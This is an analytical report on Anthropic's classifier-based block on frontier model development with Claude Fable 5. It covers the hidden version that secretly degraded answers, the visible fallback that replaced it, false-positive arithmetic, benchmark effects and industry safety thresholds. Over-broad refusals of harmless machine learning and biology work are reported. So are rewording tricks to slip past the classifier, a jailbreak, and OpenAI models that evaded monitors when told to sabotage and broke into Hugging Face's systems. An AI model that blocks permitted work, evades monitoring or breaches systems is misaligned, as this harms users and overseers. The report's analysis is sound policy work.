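In response to these dangers, *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained, detect serious misuse of computing power by their own agents, tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, and protect their software from theft. None of these four recommendations limits what a customer may ask a model to do. The paper therefore supports the premise that speed can be dangerous, but not that restricting customers is an effective response.

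Google DeepMind's stated concern is closer to Anthropic's. In its safety framework, quoted by Clymer and colleagues, it warns that people could misuse models that accelerate AI progress, and that this could lead to "the unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models".

The paper also says that proliferation could help by strengthening defences against misuse, spreading AI's benefits and preventing a few organisations from holding too much power. But once models can rapidly improve to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, it still recommends caution until there is evidence that society could withstand them. Anthropic's restriction applies well before that point, when the possible harm is smaller and less certain.

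### What forecasters expected in 2025

In August 2025 METR published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small study run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The study surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting all kinds of events), on how likely a large acceleration was and what it might lead to.

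They estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. They defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to get the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration would mean that effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

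The median expert put the chance at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. On the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups said they would learn little from better results on day-long research tasks, since many already expected AI to do very well on those by 2027.

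The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The four extreme events in the study included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but they didn't converge. The experts generally thought that such an acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

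Eighteen people are too few to represent AI researchers or forecasters in general. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. The forecasts are also out of date as a guide to speed. METR's later finding at Anthropic can't confirm or refute them, because it covers one company and uses a different measure. The study still shows that people can roughly agree about acceleration but disagree about its dangers. Better measurements of research speed may not resolve that disagreement.

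### Whether capability sets the pace

Faster AI research may not leave society much less time, because new capabilities can take years to have an effect. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years.

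This builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such work and its performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

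If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the bottlenecks, a rival that builds a model 20 days sooner won't necessarily change the world 20 days sooner. But some harms need little organisational change. A hospital may take years to approve and adopt an AI system, whereas a criminal group can use a new model to attack the hospital's computers on the day it comes out. Slow institutions could therefore delay AI's benefits and society's defences more than they delay its misuse. In that case, the bottlenecks would be a reason to want more time.

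They agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they prioritize resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over trying to stop capabilities from spreading. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, resilience also protects against models from developers that never needed Claude.

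Their position allows for some limits on AI that improves AI. According to a machine-written summary, the jointly written article *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) includes proposals to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement while letting AI's economic benefits spread. A monitoring rule would apply to every developer's internal research, including Anthropic's, whereas Fable 5's restriction applies only to outsiders.

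Another objection is that faster progress brings benefits and defences sooner. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives examples. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, down from up to a day. Claude has designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making drugs that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target.

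The examples are a good argument for giving people access to capable models, but a weaker one against this particular restriction, because the security teams and health workers were using Claude, not training competitors to it. The restriction would reduce such benefits mainly by delaying other companies' models. If a rival loses only 20 days, the public waits only about 20 days longer for any benefits its next model would bring to medicine or security, and the gain in safety is also small. The burden on researchers whose harmless work is blocked could be larger than either effect, and it depends on how accurately the classifier recognises frontier development.

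## How Anthropic's block on frontier model development works

Anthropic has tried two ways of withholding help with frontier model development. The first secretly weakened Claude's answers, and Anthropic abandoned it within days. The second passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user. Both use a classifier to pick out a few requests from a huge amount of ordinary programming, so both can affect people doing harmless work.

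### The hidden version

Anthropic disclosed the first version of the block on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, in a short passage of a 319-page system card. The passage gave three examples of work the block targeted: pipelines for pretraining (the first stage of training), distributed training infrastructure, and the design of accelerators (AI chips). Willison (2026), who quoted the passage, believed Anthropic had never before announced silent interventions of this kind.

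When Fable 5's other classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model took over. For frontier development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. For example, software could add an instruction that the user never sees.
- Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations while it writes. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and adding a fixed list to them can push its answers in a chosen direction.
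- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone. A developer can keep those weights separate and switch them on only for certain requests.

The passage didn't specify which requests would get which treatment, or how much worse the answers would be. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If each of those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of it. They may well have sent more than average, which would make the share smaller.

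Weakening a model while it works can also disrupt its reasoning. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. The company monitors such distress as part of its work on model welfare. The version it launched didn't increase apparent distress. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 prefers the later design, though it still expresses some concerns about it.

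### The reversal

Objections began within hours. They came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its critics in open-source research, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the accusation that laboratories use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected to the restriction itself, partly because it might hold back medical research.

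The secrecy also meant that an engineer who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether Claude had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had interfered. The engineer might waste a week of computing time on bad advice or give up on a design that would have worked.

The hidden safeguard also gave users it never affected reason to worry. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argued that if users feared interference in 3% of queries, the harm would be far greater than if Anthropic visibly switched models in 0.3% of cases, ten times its estimate of 0.03%. The 3% and 0.3% figures were only illustrative, but many people on social media were already confident that the true rate was well above 0.03%, and they had no way to check because the safeguard was hidden.

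Anthropic backed down on 10 June. It told Fortune (2026) that, starting that week, it would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and let users see that it had done so. Software using Claude through the API, the interface that lets other companies build on the model, would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The next day Anthropic replaced the description in the system card. According to Mowshowitz, the company also said its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans do very little.

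Anthropic ended the secrecy around the restriction but kept the restriction in place. Willison (2026) was glad the secrecy had ended but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had every right to stop its model from helping competitors, and considered the matter mostly solved.

Users had little time to try the visible version. On 12 June Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because of a separate dispute (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the models. Both returned on 1 July (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). By then Fable 5 had a new classifier to stop the jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that had prompted the order.

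### Why a visible block has to be wider

Anthropic said it had chosen secrecy because a hidden safeguard can be narrower. A rival who is openly refused help with a training system can reword the request until it gets through, learning more with each attempt about which requests are blocked. To stay effective, a visible classifier also has to flag similar requests, some of which come from people doing other work.

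Users soon joked about such tricks. Mowshowitz quotes one who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, as long as the request kept mentioning safety and never used the word "improve". The classifier may not work that way, but a rival could test wordings systematically, and visible refusals would show which ones failed.

With a hidden safeguard, the rival gets an answer every time and has to work out whether it is any good. Anthropic could therefore draw a tight boundary around the requests it wanted to restrict. It said this had allowed it to launch quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

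That advantage might not have lasted against a capable rival. Many of the targeted tasks have measurable results, such as the speed of a training run, so a rival could give the same task to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and become suspicious if the supposedly stronger model kept doing no better. A student or a small company would be less likely to run that check, so the secrecy could have worked best on the users Anthropic had the least reason to worry about.

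Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because users who see only a mediocre answer don't know there is anything to report. Users who see a notice can report an error, and when Anthropic made the change, it pointed them to feedback buttons in its apps and an appeal form for the API.

Anthropic has already narrowed its biology block, which was visible from the start. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. User reports may have influenced the decision, and the size of the cut shows how broad the block was at first.

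### What happens to a flagged request now

By late 2026 the block on frontier development covered Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, as well as Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens in the company's own apps:

1. Classifiers check every request. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document that the user merely attached can trigger the block.
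2. If a classifier flags the request as frontier development, Claude runs it again on Opus 5 in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus 5 unless the user switches back. The block may then trigger again, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing it first.

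Users can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can rewrite the request or make the switch themselves.

Software that uses the API gets no substitute model by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with a field that names the category, which is "frontier_llm" for this block. Developers can have the API retry the request on the model that Anthropic recommends, or choose up to three substitutes of their own. After a conversation switches to a substitute, the API normally sends later requests in it straight to that model for about an hour. One mistaken flag can therefore keep a developer from using the stronger model for a lot of work that the classifier would have allowed.

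The guide defines the category as requests that could help develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. This definition is broader than the "narrow set" of tasks on the help page, and it refers to competition, not safety. According to the guide, harmless machine learning work can also trigger the block.

If the block comes before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges the customer for the text of the request. It charges separately for the substitute's answer, with a credit towards the cost of processing the conversation a second time. Cybersecurity refusals at the same stage are free. Anthropic charges for frontier model development refusals to disrupt coordinated attempts to get round its safeguards.

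The charge for refused requests is unlikely to deter a frontier developer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). A refused request with 10,000 tokens of code therefore costs 8 cents, and testing 1,000 different wordings costs $80, which is negligible for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The charge could matter more to a small team whose agent repeatedly sends a large codebase that the classifier flags each time.

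The substitute has improved since June, when it was Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has no block on frontier development, so anyone can select it and ask for the same help directly.

Anthropic seems to choose which models to cover based on their capabilities. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the model's AI research abilities to be equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says Anthropic released the model on 22 September with the safeguards developed for its most capable models. If Anthropic keeps replacing the substitute with a newer model, the unrestricted help available to outsiders will keep improving, a few months behind the best that Anthropic sells.

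### Which tasks the block covers

Anthropic has changed its published examples since June. The table compares the examples in the June system card with those on the help page for Fable models, as it stood after Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and with those in the November version of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*.

| Model and date | Examples of restricted work |
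|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, late 2026 | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernel development for certain non-standard chips |
| Opus 5.5, November 2026 | Kernel development for certain accelerators |

The Fable list no longer includes pretraining pipelines and now includes kernels. The lists contain only examples, so Anthropic may still block help with pretraining pipelines. The list for Opus 5.5 is shorter, but the block isn't necessarily narrower, because Anthropic describes the classifiers on the two kinds of model as similar.

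Adding kernels to the block is understandable, since speeding them up is among the things Claude does best. Limiting the block to certain chips should spare most researchers, who use standard hardware. The block could still affect companies that design their own chips and need fast software for them, including some large AI developers.

Neither help page names the chips, so an engineer at a chip start-up or a university group with an experimental processor can't tell beforehand whether Claude will help. Publishing an exact list would solve that problem, but rivals would also learn which terms to avoid.

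### How many flags are mistakes

When the requests a classifier is meant to catch are rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if it is very accurate. Suppose that Claude receives a million requests, including 300 requests for help with frontier development. The classifier correctly flags 95% of those 300, or 285. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,700, or about 1,000. Only 22% of the roughly 1,285 flags are correct.

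These figures are invented, although 300 in a million matches Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%. With the same 300 requests and the same 95% catch rate, the share of correct flags depends on how often the classifier flags harmless requests:

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Number of wrong flags | All flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,997 | 10,282 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,285 | 22% |
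| 0.03% | 300 | 585 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 385 | 74% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 295 | 97% |

For nine out of ten of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 32 of the 999,700 harmless requests. That is very hard when much of the harmless work uses the same vocabulary and software as frontier development.

Anthropic estimated in June that the hidden version of the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so even if every flag was wrong, the classifier would have flagged only about 0.03% of harmless requests. If the estimate was right, the hidden version was more selective than the classifier in the 0.1% example. Anthropic warned users to expect more false positives from the visible version but didn't say how many.

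In a September 2026 statement, Anthropic says it charges for refusals involving frontier development, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning because its false positive rates are lowest in those three categories. The statement contains no numbers, and "lowest" means only that the rates are higher in other categories, such as cybersecurity. The developers' guide refers to "low volumes of false positives", but a block that rarely triggers can produce few false positives even if most of its flags are wrong.

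The rates also depend on what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Biology is among the three categories with the lowest rates, yet the help page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research or drug development because so many requests in those fields fall back. Anthropic therefore seems to treat a flag on drug design as correct even when the person is developing a medicine. By the same standard, it might not count a flag on a university group's chip design as a false positive. A classifier with a low rate may therefore apply Anthropic's policy accurately and still disrupt many harmless projects.

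The average across all traffic also understates how often the classifier wrongly flags machine learning work. The classifier is unlikely to flag an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe, so most wrong flags will fall on people who do machine learning. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests are harmless machine learning work and that all 1,000 wrong flags fall on them. Those users would lose the stronger model on 5% of their requests, 50 times the average rate.

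A 95% catch rate can also overstate the protection, since users can try again. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a rival would need 20 attempts on average to succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch similar ones. But a rival can also learn from each refusal. Anthropic could catch more attempts by flagging requests more readily, though it would also flag more harmless requests by mistake.

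### How the safeguards affect benchmarks

Fallbacks also make it harder for outsiders to measure what Anthropic's models can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the trouble independent testers had with Fable 5 in June. Most of the flags in the article concerned science, biology or cybersecurity, but the same problem arises whenever a classifier sends part of a test to another model.

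Testers had to decide what to do with questions that Fable 5 didn't answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index instead. The company included those answers in the score it published for Fable 5, so that score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of results, one with the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the overall index was almost the same either way, at 75.14% with the substitute and 74.92% without it. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. The lower score shows how much a user without a fallback would lose, but it is a poor measure of Fable 5's knowledge of science.

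The problem is worse on long tasks, because the model can change halfway through. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, close to the 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Excluding those tasks measures Fable 5 more cleanly, but it also removes the subjects that the classifiers flag most.

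Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that models carry out through a command line, show how much a substitute model can affect performance. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5's safeguards sent about 21% of its attempts to Opus 4.8 partway through. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, so the safeguarded version lost about 70% of its lead over Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may have been the ones on which Mythos 5 had the biggest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled to continue work that another model had begun. Chance may also account for some of the gap.

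The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so the foundation would have had to hand over its secret questions.

The block limits what outsiders can learn about Fable 5.2's ability to do AI research, which is the reason Anthropic gives for the restriction. If a tester asks Fable 5.2 to build distributed training infrastructure, the result may partly reflect Opus 5. Testing with the classifiers off would measure the underlying model, but only Anthropic can allow that, and the public can't use that version. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so two tests a month apart might differ even though the model hasn't changed. Because fallbacks are visible, testers can see which answers to exclude.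 Under the original hidden safeguard, they could have measured a weakened model without knowing it.

### Restrictions at other companies

Hidden limits on AI models' answers were already common before June. Mowshowitz points out, for instance, that AI companies train their models to avoid sexual and violent material, and that users can't see when this has affected an answer. Anthropic's first safeguard differed from such training because it weakened the model on selected requests that it could otherwise handle well.

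In its safety framework, Google DeepMind raises the same concern as Anthropic about models that speed up AI research. But a developer with this concern could respond in ways other than blocking requests, such as better protecting its models against theft.

A benchmark result allows a rough comparison with OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered at a rate of 42% for Fable 5 and 5% for Opus 5 on a test called Frontier-Bench, while those on OpenAI's Sol never triggered. But these figures cover safety classifiers in general, and a classifier aimed only at frontier development might never trigger on those tasks, so the result doesn't show whether OpenAI has one.

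## When laboratories stage a release, and who gets in early

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that sets a level of AI research ability at which the company will take extra precautions. Most of these precautions are meant to prevent theft of the model or detect problems inside the company. None of the policies requires the company to refuse customers who want help building models. Anthropic chose to add its block on frontier development while it still judged its models to be below its own threshold.

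### What the thresholds trigger

The table summarises the thresholds in the July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | What has to be true | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling | Keeps and analyses records of all critical AI development, tests its models' behaviour, attempts ambitious security projects, and publishes risk reports that an outside expert reviews |
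| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meets a set standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
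| Google, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Aims for security level 3, and makes a safety case before public release or high-risk internal use |
| Google, automation | Models could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Aims for security level 4, and makes the same kind of safety case |

Google takes its security levels from the research organisation RAND, which grades protection by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hackers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

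Anthropic's doubling test is demanding. The company compares the current pace with what it would otherwise have expected and with its fastest progress over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple every year, for a ninefold gain overall. The pace has doubled if one year now brings the 81-fold gain that used to take two. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this. The original wording could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

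For the doubling to count, automation need only plausibly explain a substantial part of it, in a way that seems likely to bring still faster progress. METR's November estimate is close to this threshold. It puts the pace at about twice the earlier one and attributes most of the increase to AI, though AI alone would bring the pace to only 1.8 times. METR's range is wide enough that Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold.

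Crossing the threshold wouldn't require Anthropic to restrict customers. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer show that no user, even one with a government's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products, which might require blocking some requests. But it presents this as a goal for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet it alone. Its firmer commitments depend on what its competitors do. If it is confident that the other relevant developers are following the recommendations, it aims to follow them too. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it would delay development and release until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead.

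OpenAI is less strict about self-improvement than about the other two dangers it tracks, which are hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Before releasing a model rated High for hacking or weapons, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse. For a model rated High for self-improvement, it needs only security controls, and customers may use the model freely for AI research. OpenAI also sets a high threshold for its Critical level of self-improvement. A company that had doubled its pace of progress would meet Anthropic's test but would still be far from OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

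Google's policy comes closest to linking outside access to AI research ability, because it requires a safety case before Google releases a model that reaches either level. The safeguards may include measures against large-scale misuse, so Google could add a block like Anthropic's. But Google expects acceleration to come more from models built into a company's working systems than from a model alone, and so argues against very costly protection from theft. The same reasoning applies to customers, who get a model without the developer's training software, data or experience.

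Even a Critical rating may delay a release only briefly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models, a hold on its largest planned training run of that kind, and stricter isolation for its experiments. OpenAI took these steps partly because, in a separate incident, another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The rating changed how the company trained and monitored Astra, but OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

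OpenAI's levels for self-improvement may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is rewriting the framework that defines them because its models are reaching levels that were hypothetical when it wrote most of the text in 2023.

### Who decides that a model has crossed

Each company judges its own models, and this is getting harder. In February Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold in its policy at the time, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". In June, when it assessed Mythos 5, it judged that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research. In August it still rated the danger from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because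 the models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

Once models reach the top of a test, the test can't measure whether the next model is twice as useful, so Anthropic must rely more on surveys and internal records. METR's May review of the February report shows how weak such evidence can be. If METR had seen only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. METR asked for larger surveys with finer answer options, and for measurements that would give earlier warning. Anthropic planned changes in response, but METR still found the case inadequate in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

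In its November review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. Both can be true because a model can speed up research enough to warrant more precautions long before it makes a catastrophe likely.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it is slow to recognise a crossing, the required review is also delayed. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report by the time it came out.

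*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, but the system card lists no outside tests for self-improvement.

### Releasing a model in steps

The thresholds don't determine who should get a model first. Developers often handle this with staged release, in which they give the model to a few users, watch what happens and then widen access.

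OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that could write fairly convincing news stories. It feared that people would use the model for spam and false news, so it published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied possible misuse. It published the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two researchers from Brown University had already published their own model of the same size. OpenAI couldn't take back any version it had published, because people kept the weights they had downloaded.

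*Structured Access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes an alternative in which the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through a service it controls. The developer can then watch for misuse, block particular uses or withdraw the model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 this way.

The developer's own staff are usually the first users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's behaviour that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before more staff could use Astra as a coding agent. A monitoring system tracked everything Astra did with tools and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI then based its monitoring of customers' use on this system. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour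 as the previous model. But Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task, so a period of internal use with few warnings is only limited evidence that the model is safe.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a stage between its staff and the public by giving Mythos Preview to the cybersecurity partners in Project Glasswing. It said it hoped to release similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June it had decided that its classifiers were good enough. Outside testers, who were offered rewards for getting round the classifiers, had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a brief test. Despite this testing, the US government intervened because of a jailbreak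 three days after Fable 5 came out.

Anthropic set no numerical standard for moving to the next stage. It preferred to release Fable 5 early with classifiers that blocked too much, then narrow them using what it learned from real traffic. Some steps had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks at first, because it expected very high demand and wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity.

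Staged release is harder to apply to AI research. A developer may find out within days that an early user has attacked a company with the model's help. But if an early user builds a better training system, it may be months before another company's stronger model appears as a result, and the developer will struggle to tell how much its own model contributed. Anthropic could instead measure the gain directly, for example by giving a few university groups the unrestricted model for a randomly chosen half of their training projects and comparing how long those projects took with the rest.

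Withdrawing access is also less effective. A customer who loses the model still has the training software it wrote.

### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

Anthropic outlined its approach to vetted access in 2024. It planned to adjust its safeguards for some partners after checking whether they were trustworthy overall and whether their intended use was beneficial.

Anthropic started with cybersecurity. In June 2026, it let partners who already had Mythos Preview switch to Mythos 5, which came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said it would keep adding partners in consultation with the US government, and later let other security organisations apply. For biology, it planned to start with a few researchers from various life science organisations. They would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards, so a vaccine researcher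 wouldn't also get help breaking into computers. By November, when Mythos 5.2 came out, organisations in both fields could apply.

Anthropic offered nothing similar for AI research in its June announcement, which didn't mention the block on frontier development. Researchers whose work triggers the block can report a mistake or use a weaker model, but neither option replaces a programme in which they could show in advance that their work is harmless.

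### What it would take to vet AI researchers

To decide on an AI researcher's application, Anthropic would need to know how much computing power the applicant has and who will receive the results, as well as whether the applicant is trustworthy and the project is beneficial. An honest person with a worthwhile project may still develop a training method that helps every frontier developer.

Computing power is the easier of these to check, and checking it would clear many applicants. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, a university group with a thousand H100s would need about eight years to reach the law's threshold, and about four even if Claude made its software twice as fast.

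A university can confirm who an academic is, and a limit on computing power would remove most of the direct danger. Publication is a bigger problem, because a frontier developer can read a paper on faster training and apply the method to far more chips than the academic had. Anthropic could demand to approve papers before publication, but few universities would accept that from a company whose products their staff study. It could instead exclude projects whose main aim is to make very large training runs faster, and let the other researchers publish freely.

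Safety researchers have good reasons to do work that looks like frontier development. A researcher studying how deception arises, for instance, may train a model to deceive, using the same software as any other developer. Anthropic could let these researchers use the full model if they agree that it can compare their requests with the project they described. It already keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so it would have the records. But some safety researchers criticise Anthropic, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether their projects are beneficial.

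Start-ups would be the hardest to vet because their circumstances change quickly. A company that trains small models to read medical scans could raise money, rent thousands of chips and start work on a general-purpose model within a year. A frontier developer could buy the company, along with any training software that Claude helped to write. Approval would have to expire if the start-up's plans, owners or computing power changed. To keep its approval, the start-up would have to reveal its plans to Anthropic, a possible competitor. An independent body could examine the plans and tell Anthropic only whether to grant access, but someone would have to pay for it and both sides would have to trust it.

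### When the government decides who gets access

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers for almost three weeks.

Anthropic's own block withholds one kind of help from everyone who uses Fable 5, whereas the government's order tried to withhold the entire model from people based on their nationality. Nationality is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model. Many AI researchers at American universities and companies are foreign nationals, and an American can work for a careless developer. A nationality restriction is also difficult to enforce. A company that sells its model to other businesses often doesn't know who is using it or what their nationality is, which may be why Anthropic had to cut off everyone.

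US export law already limits access to some technology by nationality. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules generally don't cover published information, so they are poorly suited to restricting open weights. The Commerce Department has also treated remote use of software differently from sending the software abroad, so it is less clear that the rules cover a conversation with a model whose weights never leave the developer's computers.

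The First Amendment's protection of speech may also limit what the government can do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export limits on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that this protection covers source code. Courts have still upheld some restrictions aimed at what a program does. These rulings don't settle how far the government may restrict AI models, because weights are numbers produced by training, and a developer that keeps them secret isn't publishing anything.

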